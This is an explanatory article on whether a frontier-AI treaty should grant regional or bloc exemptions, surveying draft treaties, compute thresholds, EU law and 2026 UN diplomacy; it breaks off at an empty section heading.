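# Regional and bloc exemptions in a treaty on frontier AI

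## What a regional exemption is and where international AI governance stands

A regional exemption is a treaty term that lets a region or bloc follow different rules from the other members, inspect itself, or act without the approval of the treaty's central organisation. Treaties on security, trade, nuclear material and the environment have contained such terms for about a century. Governments and researchers now propose international bodies that would limit, inspect or license the most capable AI systems. No such body exists as of December 2026, but if states create one, they will have to decide whether the European Union, a military alliance or a group led by one power should get special terms.

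### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of AI at the UN's September session by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, uses nearly the same definition. Which systems qualify changes every few months, but treaty inspectors need something fixed to measure.

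Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, so this model would come under the Act's heavier duties. Compute is an input to training, so it only roughly indicates what a model can do.

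A treaty body is an organisation that states set up under a treaty to apply its rules. Some are much stronger than others. Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, uses the term for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments negotiate restrictions on arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own inspectors, who visit nuclear sites and check states' accounts of their material. In September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for an international AI institution and compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

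A veto is the power of one member to block a decision that others support. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold one in the UN Security Council. No state holds one in the General Assembly, but most of the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states. The founders of an AI body could copy either arrangement, or require consensus, which in effect gives every member a veto. Vetoes matter to regional exemptions because a state with one may be able to block decisions to grant an exemption, review it or end it if it goes wrong.

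### Five kinds of regional exemption

Running a treaty involves setting rules, checking whether states follow them, and responding when one does not. A bloc can ask for special terms at any of these stages, so two governments that both favour "a regional exemption" may want quite different treaties. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Kind of exemption | What the bloc gains | An example for frontier AI |
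|---|---|---|
| Looser substantive rules | A weaker limit than other members have | Other members need a licence to train above 10²⁵ FLOP; the bloc's developers need one only above 10²⁶ |
| Delegated inspection | Inspectors of its own, whose findings the central body checks and relies on | An EU office inspects data centres in Germany and Spain, and the treaty body audits a sample |
| The bloc's own law among its members (a disconnection clause) | Bloc law in place of the treaty in dealings between members | Ireland and the Netherlands deal with each other under the EU's AI Act, and with Canada under the treaty |
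| Joint fulfilment | One shared limit, which the bloc divides | A bloc receives ten licences a year for large training runs and gives six of them to one member |
| Freedom to take enforcement action | Sanctions or force without central approval | An alliance imposes sanctions on a state that it suspects of a secret training run |

In the clearest case, an exemption gives a bloc looser substantive rules, so its developers may do what developers elsewhere may not. This could cause leakage, where a restricted activity moves to a place with looser rules. The effect of a disconnection clause is harder to judge from its wording alone. If the bloc's law is as strict as the treaty, the clause changes little except the legal basis. But the bloc can amend its law later, and unless the clause requires that law to meet the treaty's minimum, the limit inside the bloc could change without other states'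 consent.

Delegating inspection to a regional body does not change the treaty's limit. The effect of delegation depends on how much the central body can observe directly and whether it can send its own inspectors when it doubts a regional report.

Joint fulfilment comes from climate policy and fits AI less well. Suppose three states each have an allowance of 4 units of training compute a year. Together they have 12, which they may split 10, 1 and 1. Such a split does no harm with greenhouse gases, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. But it could matter a lot with AI, because one training run of 10 units may yield a more capable model than any run of 4. The bloc would stay within its total and still build a model that no member could have built under its own allowance. Negotiators could deal with this by capping the size of any single run as well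 as the shared total.

Freedom to take enforcement action is different because a bloc can use it against outsiders. A state that never agreed to the bloc's leadership, and may dispute the evidence, could face sanctions or an attack on a data centre without any decision by the treaty body.

### Activity exemptions, stricter rules and the borders of a region

An activity exemption permits a kind of AI work wherever it happens. For instance, a treaty might leave medical models outside its limits. An exemption is regional if moving the same training run, for the same purpose, from Munich to Texas would change the rule that applies. It is an activity exemption if only a change of purpose would do so. The two can overlap in practice, since a clause that exempts a technique used by only one bloc is effectively a regional exemption.

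A bloc that wants stricter rules than a treaty's usually needs no exemption, because most limits of this sort are minimums. The EU could ban at home an activity that the treaty allowed under licence. Disputes start when the stricter rule also applies to imports. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that at a UN committee meeting in November 2026, Ireland objected to a trade amendment that it said contained disputed language aimed at the EU's carbon border charge. The committee rejected the amendment by 110 votes to 50. A bloc that kept foreign AI models out of its market on safety grounds could expect similar disputes, and it might then want treaty language protecting its right to do so. That would be a kind of regional term, but it would not risk weakening the treaty's limits.

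Any regional exemption also needs a test for what is inside the region. This is easier for a reactor than for an AI model, whose developer may have its head office in one country, train in another and serve users everywhere. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that in June 2026 a US government directive required the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users for 18 days. A treaty limit on training would face less of this difficulty, since a large data centre has a fixed location, but an exemption that also covered the use of models would face all of it. Once a model's weights (its trained parameters) have left the developer's control, nobody can recall them from another country.

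### Where things stand in December 2026

No general international rule on frontier AI exists yet for a region to be exempt from. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap training. Without a common rule, national and regional rules differ. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia in a November 2026 paper, summarised by Biometric Update. He found that their preventive rules differ in scope and legal force, from a voluntary federal process in the United States to binding duties under Californian law and the EU's AI Act. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Governments are still proposing talks, with that deadline weeks away.

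The most prominent of these proposals is the joint statement that Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. Press reports differ on how many countries signed. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 names: leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including both Finland's president and prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries, probably by counting Finland twice.

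The signatories want companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory pre-deployment testing. They want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. In a separate point, they call on governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. The statement gives regional organisations these tasks but does not exempt them from anything. It also leaves open who would inspect, since an institution that "enables" verification could send its own staff or rely on a regional office. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement is not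 binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as missing. Russia did not sign either, so none of the five states with a Security Council veto did. The head of the European Commission and the leaders of eight of the EU's 27 members signed, but France did not, so anyone who drafts an exemption for "the European Union" will need to settle whose consent counts as the Union's. Although Britain did not sign, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the country's G20 presidency.

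The United States has a more fundamental objection, which is to global governance of AI itself. On 23 September, the Security Council held a ministerial briefing on frontier AI, its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. US diplomats had already complained of "centralized control over a critical technology" when they voted against a resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States even opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has no power over anyone. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay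 joining the United States in voting against.

Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing alone. Senior US and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The two countries then reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The deal is separate from the UN's universal processes, though the two countries might eventually meet there. China has therefore made a deal with its main rival outside any treaty body, while also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization. There are no treaty rules from which either power would need an exemption, but the two have begun to build an arrangement that a later treaty would have to accommodate.

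Singapore has come closest to proposing a treaty. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards and named the IAEA as a model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting the proposal and urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. According to Biometric Update, a convention would still have to settle whether one jurisdiction would recognise another's evaluations, and whether an international body would hold enforcement powers or leave implementation to governments. Recognising another jurisdiction's evaluations would be close to delegated inspection, and the decision on enforcement powers would determine whether there is any central approval for a bloc to bypass.

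In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, reports that the vote took place on 25 November and passed by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russian accounts differ slightly. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) dates the vote to 24 November and reports 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

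This vote is easy to over-interpret. The draft deals with non-military AI in development and would not limit anyone's training runs. Norway voted against it two months after launching an appeal for a UN-backed institution, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the whole EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and pre-empted a separate UN process on digital policy. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, Russia's deputy UN representative, Dmitry Chumakov, interpreted the result differently, saying the supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations.

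Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on an earlier UN agreement on digital policy, told Goldberg that developing countries had asked at the time whether "safety" was a way to deny them access to the technology. She sees more agreement on safety now. An exemption that only rich blocs could use might well revive the suspicion.

The UN and Barbados then hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, the outgoing UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX, with no deadline for finishing them in its report. France, absent in September, was now running its own initiative. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, and he argued that access to markets should depend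 on accepting its principles. At a Paris meeting on 9 November, governments and companies had pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). The next UN dates are an informal General Assembly meeting on 15 December and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

None of these official initiatives has yet produced a negotiated treaty text, and none contains a regional exemption. Researchers have published full draft treaties that would limit training, but it is unclear whether any of them exempts a region.

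### Three positions

Few writers have argued the regional question head-on, so the three positions that follow are partly reconstructions from draft treaties and official statements.

One view is that a treaty on frontier AI should set the same limits for every member and allow no regional exemptions, because a dangerous model built in one bloc can harm all the others. Another is that regional bodies should inspect and administer, while a central authority sets the limits, checks their work and steps in when they fail. The third is that blocs should govern themselves and coordinate where they can, either because the great powers will never accept a central authority or because it would hold too much power.

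The effect of an exemption depends heavily on which bloc gets it. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which urges mid-sized economies to build frontier models together, put the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. On those figures, looser rules for the EU would leave nearly all capacity under the general limit, while the same exemption for a US-led bloc would remove most of it.

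## The case for one rule with no regional exemptions

Supporters of a uniform treaty argue that if one uncontrolled AI system could harm everyone, each country's safety depends on the least careful place where someone can build one. Strict rules at home would then give little protection, and a regional exemption would let one bloc take risks that the whole world bears.

### The weakest-link argument

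Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the fullest version of this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's researchers expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The report includes a complete draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely.

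Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would last longer, but the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Developers in an exempt bloc would be in the same position, but the treaty would make their work legal.

Scher and colleagues also compare their draft with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). That treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. The world has so far survived those failures. Scher and colleagues argue that even one failure of a treaty on superintelligence would be unacceptable, because they consider a single superintelligent system as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

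Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose the general regime leaves a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that reaches everyone, and one exempt bloc adds a separate 5 per cent chance. The world gets through the year only if both avoid catastrophe, so the combined risk is

1 − (0.99 × 0.95) = 1 − 0.9405 = 5.95%.

Making the general regime perfectly safe would reduce the combined yearly risk only to 5 per cent, while bringing the bloc's risk down to 1 per cent would reduce it to 1.99 per cent. If the original rates continued for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 46 per cent, compared with just under 10 per cent from the general regime alone. Three such blocs would raise the yearly risk to about 15 per cent.

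Multiplying the figures assumes that the two risks are independent, meaning that the chance of a catastrophe in one place is the same whether or not one happens in the other. They may not be, because failures would tend to coincide if developers everywhere used the same flawed training method. The assumption makes little difference here, since the combined risk could be as low as 5 per cent if the catastrophes tended to coincide and would be 6 per cent if they never happened in the same year.

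The exemption's effect on risk under the general regime matters more. Developers outside the bloc might cut corners to keep up with those inside it, or move work there. If that raised the general risk from 1 to 3 per cent, the total would be 7.85 per cent. The total could also fall if the bloc's researchers used their freedom to find safety methods that everyone then adopted.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

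The draft sets one scale of limits for all members, based on training compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors at the site, and only approved training methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 36 times as much training compute as the limit. The ban would also have ruled out models already released by 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They counted between 50 and 100 existing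 models above the limit in mid-2025. People could keep using these, since the weights of many are already public, but nobody could improve them with large amounts of further training.

To check compliance, inspectors would track AI chips, which are easier to find than software. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴, so smaller clusters could stay outside the system at fairly low risk. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. But if inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

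The draft also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵), which is below even the monitoring threshold. If a regional exemption covered research, even a bloc with very few chips could weaken the compute limit everywhere by publishing a better algorithm.

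Members would have to stop people in their territory from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each state would be responsible for stopping the part that happens on its territory.

The treaty would also affect states that stayed out of it. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, while chip sales among members would normally go ahead. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters before leaving.

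As a last resort, any member could sabotage or attack facilities where it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, even in a country that had not joined the treaty. The treaty's governing council would review the action, but the member would not need its approval first. This resembles the freedom to enforce the treaty that a bloc might seek as an exemption, except that every member would have it. The draft therefore has one set of limits but leaves much of the enforcement to individual states.

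### Why it exempts activities and not regions

Article IV(4) lets the treaty's technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director-general considers safe, though the governing council can veto them. Some of these projects could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and others, between the two thresholds, could receive approval by default. The draft contains no similar exception for regions.

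Scher and colleagues do not discuss regional exemptions directly, but their reasoning explains why exempting models by region differs from exempting them by purpose. A model's purpose gives some indication of what it can do. For example, a system trained only to read medical scans is unlikely to be able to plan a cyberattack. But a general-purpose model would be equally capable wherever it was trained, including in an exempt region.

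A developer could abuse an activity exemption by calling a general-purpose model a medical one. Inspectors would have to examine the training data and test the model, but they could check whether it met the condition that justified the exemption. With a regional exemption, they could confirm that a data centre was in the right place but still not know how dangerous its models were.

Taiwan is the hardest territory for the draft to cover. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI chips, and Taiwan's disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the agency. A similar agreement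 on AI would place Taiwan under the same limits and inspections as members without ordinary membership.

Article VII(5) comes closer to special treatment because it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security, and relies more on automated monitoring there. The rule applies in every country, but it would most help states with many military and intelligence data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might see this as unfair. Control over the treaty's uniform limit would also be very unequal, because the United States and China would at first have powers that no other member had, including the right to approve or refuse monitored training runs anywhere.

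### A conditional pause and an earlier compute cap

A uniform treaty could also be more permissive. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and examine development above it. That development would continue unless the institutes found the risk unacceptable, in which case governments would have to make the developer pause. The proposal gives no number for the threshold.

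The institutes would examine models at intervals during training, with access to some of their inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit developers' security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. Ideally, the treaty would cover both civilian and military models. Scholefield and colleagues think it could not be effective without the United States and China.

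They also state that, "contrary to some proposals", they do not propose an exemption for an international research institute, and they name four proposals that do. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and set an absolute ban at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Taking Control*, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a Multinational AGI Consortium. Miotti also developed this idea in a paper with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a joint laboratory exceed a "tolerable" level of risk, but not an "unacceptable" one.

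Scholefield and colleagues do not explain the refusal, but it fits the weakest-link argument. An international laboratory could also lose control of a system, and its international status would not limit the damage. If that is a reason to refuse an exemption to a laboratory that serves all members, it is a stronger reason to refuse one to a bloc that serves only its own. The case for a laboratory is that someone may need to study powerful systems to learn how to control them, and that one closely watched site is safer than many. A bloc with several competing companies would not have that advantage.

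The Conditional Treaty might be less uniform in practice than it looks. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would need to accept each other's results, because some may have enough access and security clearance only for models developed in their own jurisdiction. An American institute would then mostly judge American models. The proposal doesn't define "unacceptable risk" numerically, so a lenient institute could give domestic developers something close to a regional exemption even though no clause grants one.

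*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Scholefield and colleagues credit to both Miotti and Wasil, is an earlier draft with the same basic design as MIRI's. It banned systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and required regulation above 10²¹. It was stricter than MIRI's draft in that it prohibited possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. But it had no rule against selling chips to non-members, and it left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

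Article XI of the draft treaty lets "any State or group of States" add rules, provided that these do not interfere with the treaty's obligations. The EU could therefore be stricter than the treaty but could not raise the cap. The planned agency would research highly powerful AI, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft leaves unclear whether the agency could exceed the cap before then. The Conditional Treaty settles this question by refusing any exemption.

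### If the harm is local or gradual

The argument for uniformity is much weaker for harms that stay near their source. If a bloc allows biased hiring software, the people who apply for jobs there suffer most. Even for very serious accidents, the risk to outsiders depends on how many accidents have effects that cross the border. In the earlier example, if half of the exempt bloc's catastrophes stayed inside it, the yearly risk to everyone else would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.975), or about 3.5 per cent instead of 5.95 per cent.

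Risk may also rise gradually with capability, with no point at which one system suddenly threatens everyone. If so, a bloc with few chips and no leading developer might add very little risk. Refusing it an exemption would still deprive it of some useful technology, and other countries would gain almost nothing.

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive many AI risks, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks and political repression. Their case rests on the risk of losing control of AI and the difficulty of predicting which training run would cause it. They add that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may be so hard to defend against that a single release could hurt people everywhere. For these reasons, they prefer a limit that is too low to one that is too high.

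Whether this reply succeeds depends on how likely loss of control is. Scher and colleagues often use a 10 per cent chance of human extinction and argue that no other industry would accept such a figure. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents gave a lower chance. If both risks in the example were a hundred times smaller, the exempt bloc would raise the yearly risk from 0.01 to about 0.06 per cent. That could still be too much when everyone's life is at stake, but a government could reasonably weigh it against other goals.

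Scholefield and colleagues leave out risks to jobs, the environment and equality because the proposals they review do not directly apply to those risks. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, Barten suggests that a framework convention might deal with them later. So someone could support a single worldwide limit on training and still want regions to make their own rules on hiring, privacy or deepfakes. The case against exemptions applies only to systems that could cause harm far beyond the place that permitted them.

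### If the major states refuse

A uniform rule does not bind a state that rejects it. If the bloc in the example stays outside the treaty, its 5 per cent risk remains, and refusing it an exemption achieves nothing. This is a real danger, because no state with a Security Council veto signed even the non-binding appeal of September 2026.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept their draft. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten their own countries. The two powers could then bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to chips, with sanctions for states that refused. This plausibly explains how smaller states might join, but it explains less well why Washington and Beijing would, since nobody has comparable leverage over them.

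The proposals rely on states changing their minds. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft from May 2026, says that states often lack the will for a policy until they suddenly have it, and suggests that a crisis, a near miss or strong public demand might change their position. Scholefield and colleagues are more guarded. They think people may respond only to evidence of actual harm, so they want companies to report incidents now. Reporting would build support for a treaty if the early incidents were serious but limited, but it would come too late if the first major incident were the catastrophe that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

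Scher and colleagues also describe how the two powers could approach the full treaty in stages. They would first make joint promises, such as not using AI to attack power grids, and begin tracking chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test the inspection methods. The US–Chinese deal on AI incidents in September 2026 looks a little like the second stage, but it is far from a ban on training, and governments could stop at any stage.

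Miotti's draft would be easier to bring into force, since only two countries would have to ratify it. But if neither were a leading developer, the cap would be uniform among its members and still miss nearly all the training it was meant to stop. A commenter on Barten's post doubted that the leading states would bind themselves at all, and suggested that the EU, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could try to influence them instead.

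Delay also makes a uniform rule harder to design. Scher and colleagues want to stop before developers train models that can do much of AI research themselves. After that, limiting training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people used existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models were not obviously at that point, but negotiators would now have to reassess this. If models have passed it, the treaty would need more intrusive inspections, and a bloc that already disliked outside inspectors would have another reason to ask for an exemption.

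## The case for regional bodies under a central authority

Even a treaty with one limit for everyone needs people to issue permits and visit data centres. On the middle view, regional bodies would do this work and write the detailed rules, while a central authority would set what every member must achieve and have the final say. Chapter VIII of the UN Charter similarly leaves the Security Council in charge of enforcement by regional organisations. Nobody seems to have set out this arrangement in full for frontier AI, so the case for it draws on a proposal for certifying national regulators, a study of regional forums and the law of the European Union.

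### Why use regional bodies at all

EU lawyers call the underlying principle subsidiarity: a higher authority should act only where lower ones cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. For frontier AI, the weakest-link argument supports a common limit set by the central authority, but checking the chips in a Finnish data centre doesn't obviously require its staff.

Some regions already have the necessary law and staff. The EU has the AI Act and an AI Office to supervise developers. It also has a nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, that works alongside the IAEA. A new treaty body would have to recruit engineers and wait for its members to pass laws before it could do much.

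Regional inspectors would also know the local languages, company registers and electricity suppliers, which could help them find an undeclared data centre. Local knowledge matters even more for how people use AI. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a Cambridge study of AI policy outside the main Western institutions, gives the example of the roughly 117 million people who work in very small businesses in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Rules that rely on employers with legal departments would miss most of them. But a large training run needs much the same chips and power in Jakarta as in Texas, so this argument supports regional rules on use more than regional limits on training.

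Some governments also distrust a distant body. Turobov and colleagues quote an ASEAN complaint that only seven of the UN's 193 members took part in all the major AI governance initiatives, and 118 in none. African Union officials objected that most meetings took place in rich countries' cities, where travel is expensive. The African Union also wants states to control data generated on their own networks, partly to prevent what it regards as digital colonialism. A government with these worries might admit an inspector from a neighbouring country more readily than one from Washington or Beijing, although neighbours can be rivals too.

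Regional bodies could also reduce the central authority's workload. Suppose it had to assess the regulators of all 193 UN members. Assessing the EU (27 members), the African Union (54) and ASEAN (11) as single units would reduce the number of assessments from 193 to 104. The reduction would be much smaller for frontier training, because most of the computing capacity is in the United States and China, which belong to none of these blocs.

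### What regional organisations do on AI now

Turobov and colleagues examined 327 official documents and press releases issued from 2015 to 2024 by ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a voluntary forum of 21 economies that includes the United States and China. They used a language model to label themes in the documents, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand.

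The African Union, APEC, ASEAN and the G20 shared ten priorities, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy. None was a limit on training AI models. AI risks were among the 15 most frequent themes in the African Union's and G20's documents, but not in APEC's or ASEAN's.

The study's main idea is functional equivalence, meaning that different rules can achieve the same result. To reduce bias, for instance, APEC favours supervised trials of new systems, while ASEAN asks organisations that deploy AI to build in safeguards. The African Union wants to narrow the social gaps that AI might widen, and the G20 calls for more representative training data. Turobov and colleagues conclude that these different methods produce the same safety outcome. The documents they studied can't establish this, because they record what the forums intended, and nobody measured the results, such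 as whether loan applicants in Lima and Jakarta were treated equally fairly.

Turobov and colleagues also defend regional governance against the charge that it lacks enforcement. They argue that regional bodies can secure more compliance by training officials and sharing expertise than penalties can, since a country without qualified staff can't carry out complex safety checks however large the fine. This is a good argument about states that want to comply, but it doesn't help much with a state that has excellent engineers and a reason to hide a training run.

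One reply to fears of a race to the bottom is that ASEAN and the African Union are writing AI frameworks and training workers rather than advertising weak rules. This is mildly reassuring, but neither organisation has yet had to choose between its framework and a frontier developer offering to build a huge data centre.

For now, ASEAN and the African Union look better suited to the tasks that the September 2026 statement gave regional organisations, such as sharing incident reports, than to enforcing a compute limit. ASEAN works by consensus and its AI guidance is voluntary. The African Union has more ambitious plans but, as Turobov and colleagues acknowledge, it lacks the capacity to enforce them fully.

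### Certifying a region

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) offers the most detailed design that a regional system could use. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. The organization would set minimum standards, then assess whether a state had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the developers.

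Failing certification would bring trade penalties. Certified states would refuse imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified places, and could stop selling AI chips to those places. The organisation could also make enforcing these bans a condition of certification, so that a state that didn't enforce them would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues cite 2022 research by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims.

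Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. The standards get their force from access to large markets. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short, and China and the EU have related rules.

Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example, that AI standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training, developers would describe the data, procedure and hardware to their national regulator. Leaving this work to national regulators would make it harder for foreign inspectors to learn commercial secrets. States too small to run a regulator could ask the international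 organisation to monitor companies for them.

Trager and colleagues write about certifying states, so certifying a region would extend their idea. A region could reasonably qualify if its rules bound all its members and it had an agency able to enforce them. The EU currently comes close for civilian AI. APEC and ASEAN do not, because their AI rules are not binding. An African inspectorate could still do for its members what the international organisation would do for small states, while each country remained responsible for enforcement.

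Withdrawing certification from a region would be harder than withdrawing it from a state. Suppose 26 EU members enforced the standards and one stopped. Decertifying the whole Union would punish the 26 that complied and cut other states off from one of the world's largest markets, so those states would be tempted to overlook the failure. Suspending only the offender would be fairer, but goods and services move freely inside the EU, so products containing its AI could still reach the outside world through other members. The treaty would probably need a smaller penalty, such as sending inspectors from the central authority into that country.

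### What the EU could sign

The EU is the strongest candidate for a regional role, but its members can't freely accept treaty duties that affect common EU rules. Lawyers call this the ERTA doctrine, after a 1971 judgment about a European road transport agreement. The reasoning is that if Germany made a promise to Canada that conflicted with an EU rule, it would have to break one of them.

Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now contains the doctrine. It gives the Union the exclusive right to conclude an international agreement where doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The EU's Court of Justice decides whether a planned agreement may do this by comparing it with EU law in force, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *It takes one to tango* (2014) explains in its account of an intellectual property case.

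EU governments recently applied the test to AI when they approved the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). Because the convention overlaps heavily with the AI Act, they concluded that only the Union should become a party. They also decided that the Union would carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law, which gives EU law much the same role as a disconnection clause would.

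Voting is more awkward, because the Union would be one party but wants 27 votes in the convention's governing conference, one for each member state. If it can't get them, the Council of the EU expects the Commission to propose letting member states join as well. A frontier AI body could face the same demand. If it agreed, it would have to supervise a regional inspectorate whose bloc held 27 votes on the body's decisions.

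A treaty on frontier AI would need its own legal assessment, because the Council of the EU left the division of powers between the Union and its member states in future AI agreements to be decided case by case. The AI Act already sets duties for developers of the most capable models, so the Union would probably have the power to agree to a treaty that changed those duties. It is less clear who could agree to a ban on training, because the Act mainly governs models that reach the EU market and generally excludes research and development before that point.

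### What the Commission can and cannot enforce

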